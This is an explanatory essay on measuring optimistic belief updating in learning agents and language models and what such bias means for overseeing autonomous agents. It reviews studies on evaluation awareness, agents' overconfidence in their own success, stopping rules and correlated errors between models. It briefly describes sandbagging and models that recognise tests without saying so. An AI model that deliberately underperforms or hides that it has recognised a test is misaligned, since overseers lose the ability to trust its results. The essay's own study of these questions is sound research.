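Many reinforcement-learning agents cannot read a prompt about a scanner, but a researcher can test their learning rule by reversing the sign of every reward. The researcher uses a recording of an agent's experience that lists each situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. Two copies of the learning algorithm process this recording in the same order, one with the original rewards and the other with their negatives, so a gain of 1 becomes a loss of 1.

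If the algorithm learns equally from good and bad surprises, every value estimate in one copy will be the negative of its counterpart in the other, so the two will add up to zero. Suppose the recording contains a long series of fair coin flips that win or lose 1. With equal learning rates, one copy might estimate a flip's value at 0.03 because of a few lucky results, but the other would then estimate it at −0.03. If the learning rate for good surprises were four times the rate for bad ones, the estimates would average 0.6 in both copies, so their sum would average 1.2.

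The two copies must start as mirror images as well. If the algorithm keeps a table of values, the researcher can start every value at zero. For a neural network, the researcher can copy the initial weights and reverse the sign of the final layer's weights and biases, which reverses every initial estimate. Any limits the algorithm puts on rewards must also be the same for gains and losses.

Both copies should estimate the value of the behaviour in the recording, without taking a maximum over the available actions. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, the highest value is 1 with the original rewards and 0 with the reversed ones, so Q-learning's estimates of the best outcome would add up to 1 even if it made no errors. Once the researcher has tested the update rule separately, a second run with the maximum can show how much the maximum inflates the estimates for the original rewards.

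The researcher then has an agent repeat the recorded behavior many times and compares the value estimates with the average discounted return the agent receives. This catches errors that do not depend on the sign of the reward. For example, an algorithm that doubled every value would pass the mirrored-reward test because its estimates would still add up to zero. For a distributional agent, the comparison should use the average of its estimates.

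### Familiar experiments

Language models are trained on text that describes many psychology experiments and their results, so a model could reproduce a famous bias because the prompt identifies the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else in a group gives the same obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. When the prompt presented this as an ordinary task, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time. Replacing the lines with invented symbols reduced this to 39.2%. Two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

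Without such a label, familiarity seems to matter less. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to identify published studies from their materials. Open-weight models gave the exact title 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%, and recognising a study did not seem to affect how closely a model's answers matched people's. A model could recognise the type of experiment without knowing the title, but *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) also found that paraphrasing or anonymising two studies changed the models' scores for reproducing human results by at most 5.2 points. In a well-known trust game, two models usually recognised the experiment but still failed to reproduce what people did.

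The main precaution is to keep words such as "bias" and "optimism" out of the prompt, because they can change a model's answers directly. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 about optimism bias, its average probability estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. A separate set of trials with the bias named in the prompt would show how much a label could distort the scanner test.

Invented content reduces familiarity, but it can also make a model rely on irrelevant details. In another of Bose's experiments, a suggested number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answer when the model could recall the true quantity, but almost completely determined the answer when the quantity was invented. That may have been reasonable, since the model had no other information to use. The scanner prompt avoids this problem by stating both the starting odds and the scanner's reliability.

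### Recognising a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it does not know which test it is taking. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The absence of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

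Looking inside the model does not fully solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary prompts in all six models it studied. However, Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods could not reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it had recognised a particular prompt as a test. They checked this with a version of Qwen3.5-27B they had trained to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test.

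Under their main prompt, this model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to multiple-choice exam questions, but to no more than 0.2% of its answers in two sets of agentic tasks. Rates may differ for other models, but this gap is a reason to place the scanner's report within a longer task, such as a repair job with files to read and forms to fill in, instead of asking an isolated question about probability.

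Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes models' behaviour, and Donnelly and colleagues cite some that found only small effects on their answers. Subtracting the results of the neutral version would partly cancel a general effect, such as more careful arithmetic. An effect only on answers about the model's own project would be a more serious problem. The researcher can check for this by telling the model in half the trials that it is being tested and seeing whether the optimism effect changes.

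### Models that calculate the answer

A capable model may recognise the scanner task as an exercise in Bayes' rule and calculate the correct answer. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI models to infer which of two cages a sample of balls came from, given the starting odds and the contents of each cage. GPT-3.5 often ignored the starting odds. GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra. GPT-4o did better than people, and o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, was close to perfect.

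Models released since then should find the scanner task easy if they can reason before answering. A gap of zero would then show that the model can apply the formula to stated numbers, but it might still favour good news when it isn't given the numbers. If a model's reasoning contains mistakes, the researcher can check whether more of them raise the estimated probability of success than lower it.

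Reasoning can also hide a change that appears when reasoning is switched off. When Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. The scanner test and the planted-bias control should therefore be run both with and without reasoning where the model allows it.

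A second version of the task can leave out the numbers that make the calculation possible. Instead of the scanner's report, the model might read a technician's remark that the part "looks more like type K". Nobody knows exactly how strong this evidence is, but the neutral version shows how much weight the model gives it when the answer doesn't affect its own project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such remarks move the model from 50% to 62% or 38% in the neutral version, and to 64% or 45% when they concern its own project. The model then gives the unfavourable remark a weight of 0.29 bits instead of 0.71, a discount of more than half.

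## Agents' estimates of their own success and what they mean for oversight

An agent that works for hours without supervision has to judge whether it will succeed, and the people overseeing it often rely on that judgment. Language models asked to estimate their own success have mostly been overconfident. This could result from optimistic updating or from a high starting estimate that hardly changes.

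### Nine paid contracts

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try each one. Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, although most Claude models were worse at this than several of the GPT and Llama models.

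In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It saw nine tasks one at a time, stated its chance of solving each one, and accepted or declined the contract for it. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

The researchers built 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They drew the solvable tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and the unsolvable ones from 193 that none had solved, with small adjustments for two models released later. Half the tasks across the sequences were solvable, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and choosing perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

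The models differed greatly in how much they learned. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the start, its estimates barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average estimate fell as low as 50%.

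Sonnet 3.5's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate did. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold in its own stated estimates, and they attribute the high thresholds to risk aversion. If a model that has earned nothing so far accepts a contract only when it estimates its chance of success at above 75%, then in expected-utility terms losing $1 lowers its utility three times as much as gaining $1 raises it, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. But a model could also make the same choices because it treats its own stated percentages as inflated.

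### Did the models favour good news?

Barkan and colleagues report each model's average estimate at each position in the sequence. They do not separate the changes that followed a success from those that followed a failure, so their results do not show whether any model updated with an optimism bias.

The averages fit several kinds of learner. Suppose a model starts at 80% and succeeds on half of its contracts. If it ignores the results, its average estimate stays at 80%. If it learns four times as much from successes as from failures, its average also stays at 80%, because that is where its estimate settles when successes and failures are equally common. If it learns equally from both but very slowly, with a learning rate of 0.02, its average is still about 76% after eight contracts.

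Persistent overconfidence may therefore reflect weak updating after both successes and failures. The existing data could help settle this, since solvable and unsolvable tasks appear equally often at every position. A researcher could compare the estimates a model gives right after a success with those it gives right after a failure.

The experiment's design would complicate that comparison, because the models learned the result of a contract only if they accepted it. Suppose half the tasks are solvable, and a model accepts 80% of those and 60% of the unsolvable ones. It succeeds on 57% of the contracts it takes, although it could solve only 50% of the tasks offered. The model also does not learn that it could have solved a task it declined. Making it attempt some contracts even if it declined them would fix both problems, much as forced-choice trials do in bandit tasks.

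Second, the prompt told models to take particular note of contracts they had accepted and failed, because these showed overconfidence. A model that responded more to failures than to successes might simply have been following this instruction. The experiment would need a version of the prompt that mentions successes and failures neutrally.

### Estimates during and after longer tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each call.

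All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting predicted their own success no better than the others did.

The Sonnet models' confidence tended to rise quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they failed. They were responding to some real difference between the two, but on the failed tasks their estimates still moved the wrong way. Discounting bad news would produce this pattern, but so might unbiased updating if the agent received little bad news, for instance because its faulty code ran without errors. Nobody measured how strong the evidence was at each step.

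Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model attempt each of 100 harder software tasks and other copies estimate its chance of success. The copy that judged before the work began could read the task and the existing code. The copies that judged during the work also saw the steps so far. Two more copies judged after seeing the finished code, and one of them was told to look for bugs first.

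| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates fell during the work, unlike those of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models, and Claude's ended below its true success rate. But the drops did little to distinguish successes from failures, since Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Kaddour and colleagues asked the observing copies to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

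The estimates in each model's column come from different copies of the model, so they don't show one belief changing over time. The copy of Claude that judged the finished code had not seen the earlier false starts, so the rise from 17% to 61% is not a response to good news. Kaddour and colleagues also report that 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Any agent whose estimates are generally too high will produce a gap like this, however it updates its beliefs.

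Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT it lowered the estimates almost equally on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates would have removed the overconfidence more completely. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests the search found real problems, though neither difference was statistically significant. The search also cost more than twice as much per task.

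The value of an agent's estimate of its own success seems to depend on when an overseer asks for it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on research questions that took many web searches. The models' average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs ended in a correct answer.

Li and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well agents' confidence separated successes from failures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through a task and 0.85 at the end. They suggest that agents often switch from one line of search to another, so low confidence midway may concern an approach the agent is about to drop. On command-line tasks, where early mistakes have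 lasting effects, three models scored between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of a run when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was incorrect. Finding a page that confirms an answer may be stronger evidence than failing to find one, which could explain the difference without an optimism bias.

### How an updating bias would delay stopping

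A real updating bias could make an agent persist much too long. Suppose an agent gives its plan an 80% chance of working and will abandon it once the chance falls below 40%. It runs a series of checks, and each failed check halves the odds that the plan will work.

| Failed checks | Estimate with full weight on bad news | Estimate with half weight on bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 74% |
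| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 59% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 11% | 41% |
| 6 | 6% | 33% |

The unbiased agent stops after three failures and the biased one after six. After the sixth failure, the biased agent still gives the plan a 33% chance, when the evidence supports only 6%.

Overconfidence at the start can cause a similar delay. An agent that starts at 95% and updates correctly will stop after five failures. An overseer who knows that an agent's starting estimates are too high can lower them or raise the threshold for stopping. An updating bias is harder to correct in this way because the error depends on what the agent has seen.

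Suppose the first eight checks alternate between passes and failures, and that each pass should double the odds of success and each failure should halve them. An unbiased agent is then back at 80% and will stop after three more failures. An agent that gives passes full weight and failures half weight has reached 94% and will stop only after ten more. The more mixed evidence the biased agent sees, the more failures it takes to make it stop.

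### Decisions that rest on an agent's estimate

When failure is expensive, overestimates do the most damage at the start of a task. If success earns $1 and failure costs $3, a task is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 75%. An agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time will expect to make 8 cents per task on average. If it actually succeeds 22% of the time, it will lose an average of $2.12.

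An agent may persist with a task for reasons other than biased updating. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) explains that people often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, which organisational researchers call escalation of commitment. Bose looked for this sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B and found essentially none, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But he told the model in his scenarios that continuing had poor prospects. An agent might respond sensibly to that statement and still be slow to reach the same conclusion from a series of failed checks.

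An agent may also use its confidence to decide when to ask for help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of obtaining confidence estimates from agents and found that all three gave estimates well above the agents' success rates. The estimates were still useful for ranking tasks. If nearly all of an agent's estimates are above 70%, a rule to ask for help below 50% will rarely take effect, but a rule to ask about the 20% of tasks where it is least confident could still work.

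An updating bias could also distort the ranking. In the stopping example, the biased agent would give different estimates to two plans with the same 80% chance of success if one had been through eight checks with mixed results and the other had not been checked. The agent would ask for help with the unchecked plan first, although both needed it equally.

Optimism bias would make an agent's progress reports too favourable even if the agent reported its beliefs honestly. An overseer should therefore ask for the checks themselves, including how many passed and failed, as well as the agent's overall estimate, so that the overseer can weigh the evidence independently.

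Oversight also depends on how people respond to an agent's reports. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned how far to trust an AI system from its stated confidence and its results. In one condition, their general trust changed more when the system was wrong (a fitted learning rate of 0.46) than when it was right (0.29). In another condition, it changed more when the system was right. A few confident mistakes may therefore undo much of the trust an agent has earned, though how quickly depends on what people expect of it.

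Agents also judge work that is not their own. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 1,099 machine-learning research proposals drawn from conference submissions, with the results removed. Expert reviewers had rated the soundness of the original papers. On average, the models judged 74% of the weak proposals to be sound, and Llama 3.3 70B did so for 98% of them.

Ho and colleagues call this an optimism bias, but the models made a single judgment and received no new information, so the result is not evidence about belief updating. It could reflect a general tendency to approve whatever a prompt contains. The reviewers had also seen the full papers, which may have revealed weaknesses that were not visible in the proposals.

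### Outside checks and better training

The most direct protection is to avoid basing decisions on the agent's belief. An overseer can require the agent to stop after three failed checks, however confident it says it is, or use tests that the agent cannot edit. In the stopping example, the three-check limit would stop the biased agent three attempts earlier, but it would work poorly for an agent whose checks often fail for reasons unrelated to the plan.

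Li and colleagues compared two less rigid rules. Under the first, the agent paused to rethink whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. Under the second, it finished the run and started again if its final confidence was below 90%. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. Low confidence was a more reliable sign of failure at the end of a run than halfway through, which helps explain the result. Halfway through, confidence was below 90% in 96% of the runs that would fail, but only 64% of the runs below that threshold failed, hardly more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. At the end, confidence was below 90% in 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the runs below the threshold had failed.

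Researchers can also try to predict an agent's success from activity inside the model, without relying on the agent's own report. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the internal activity of agents as they chose actions and how that activity changed over a task. On three sets of programming tasks, this worked better than methods that used only the models' outputs. The researchers tested only fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Such a predictor also needs examples with known outcomes, and may stop working when the model or its tasks change.

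Another approach is to train the agent to give accurate estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model at each step of a task according to how close its confidence came to the eventual outcome. The main part of the reward was

1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.79 on average if it states 30%, but only 0.54 if it states 80%. No other answer earns more than the true probability does.

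In a simulated household, this training reduced the typical gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at its tasks. From the first step, the trained agent's estimates predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better starting estimates, so such training might correct an agent's overconfidence but leave a bias in how it updates. Hathidara ran each version of the household training only once, so it is unclear how reliably the method works.

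Overseers should measure updating again after each round of post-training, because a bias measured in one version of a model may be absent or reversed in the next. In Cho and Koshiyama's comparison, post-training moved models' stated probabilities in different directions.

Tests also need to cover the whole agent, not just the language model, because the program around the model may add its own asymmetry to how the agent updates its confidence. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that try to agree on words for things. After each round, the program adds 0.25 to an agent's confidence in its word if the round succeeded and subtracts 0.20 if it failed. An agent's confidence will therefore tend to rise towards the maximum if it succeeds in more than four rounds out of nine.

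### Second opinions with shared errors

Asking several models seems an obvious way to catch one model's mistakes, but it helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had language-model agents bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. Each question had one correct answer and one incorrect one. The researchers measured the correlation, ρ, between the errors of different agents and used it to calculate how many independent forecasters a group of N agents was worth:

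effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.70, which made the group equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is also about 1.4. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% achieved by a single copy working alone.

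Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, post-training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models with 70 billion parameters, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. So post-training can make a model more accurate while making a second copy less useful as a check. But the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more likely than in ordinary work.

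Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Because all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome, this correlation exaggerates how alike the models are. If two forecasters independently guessed 40% or 60% at random for each of a series of fair coin flips, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96.

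The same study has better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is not necessarily optimism, since a yes can be bad news. The website's human forecasters were considerably more accurate than any of the models, so some of the models' errors were probably avoidable, although the forecasters could follow the news while a question was open.

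Averaging several models' estimates cannot remove an error they all share. If a task has a 30% chance of success and two models put it at 76% and 80%, the average is 78%. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models' estimates before the work began predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When copies of the models looked for bugs in the finished code, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those. Part of that improvement may have come simply from lower estimates, because most attempts failed.

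A second opinion is most useful when it is based on different evidence, such as a test result or the judgment of a person who knows the system. An overseer can estimate how much a second model adds by checking how often it catches the first model's mistakes on tasks with known outcomes.

### Whether to correct the bias

The argument for correcting agents' estimates of their own success is that more accurate estimates lead to better decisions. In the contract experiment, the models that became more selective earned more. An agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can also decline a task or ask for help before it does damage.

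However, Barkan and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge currently limits some risks from misuse and from agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One of their examples is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model aims to score 60 on a 100-question test and estimates that it can solve 90 of the questions. It picks 30 of those 90 at random and deliberately answers them wrongly. If it can really solve only 70 of the 90, it will score about 47, and the unexpectedly low score may reveal the sandbagging. Similarly, in a cyberattack where one failed step leads to detection, an agent that cannot predict which steps will fail is easier to catch.

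This protection is unreliable. An overconfident agent may be easier to catch because it attempts more harmful actions, but some of those attempts will succeed. Barkan and colleagues expect that calibration could improve rapidly in future models, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve it because customers want agents that stop when they should.

An overseer could instead correct the estimates without giving the corrected figures to the agent. If an agent has succeeded on only 35% of the tasks where it estimated an 80% chance, the overseer can use 35% when deciding which work to check. This improves oversight, but it does not directly improve the agent's self-knowledge or help it decide when to stop. A fixed correction will also fail if the error in the estimates depends on the agent's history of passes and failures.

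In some cases the asymmetry may need no correction. Learning more from gains can increase an agent's rewards when payouts are poor or its choices are noisy. *Learning to Trust* makes a related argument about people, suggesting that they learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI system. Its evidence is fitted learning rates, which can be unequal for other reasons, but bad news from an unreliable check deserves less weight.

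In the stopping example, suppose a check fails 90% of the time when the plan is broken. If it also fails 45% of the time when the plan works, each failure should halve the odds that the plan works. If it fails 64% of the time when the plan works, each failure should reduce those odds by only about 30%, as the "biased" agent did, and stopping after six failures would be correct. Before correcting an agent for ignoring bad news, an overseer should find out how often the checks raise false alarms.

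Correcting for optimism can also make models reject too many good proposals. Ho and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told models to call a proposal weak unless it was clearly strong. The share of weak proposals that the models accepted fell from 74% to 20%, but the share of good proposals they accepted fell from 92% to 36%. With both kinds of proposal weighted equally, the models were right 59% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models under the ordinary prompt, rejected every good proposal under the strict one.

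Some models already give bad news too much weight without such a prompt. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, the model revised its estimates of patients' risk more after signs of worsening than after signs of improvement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, the model overreacted to contrary advice when it could not see its own answer. Training such models to give bad news more weight would worsen this bias.

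An agent that gave each failed check double its proper weight would lower its estimate of success from 80% to 50% and then to 20%, and would stop after two failures. The plan would actually have a 50% chance of working at that point, so half of the plans it abandoned would have succeeded. An overseer would not normally see the successes an alarmed agent gave up, though they would notice the time an optimistic agent wasted. The overseer could find the lost successes only by letting a random sample of the abandoned tasks continue.
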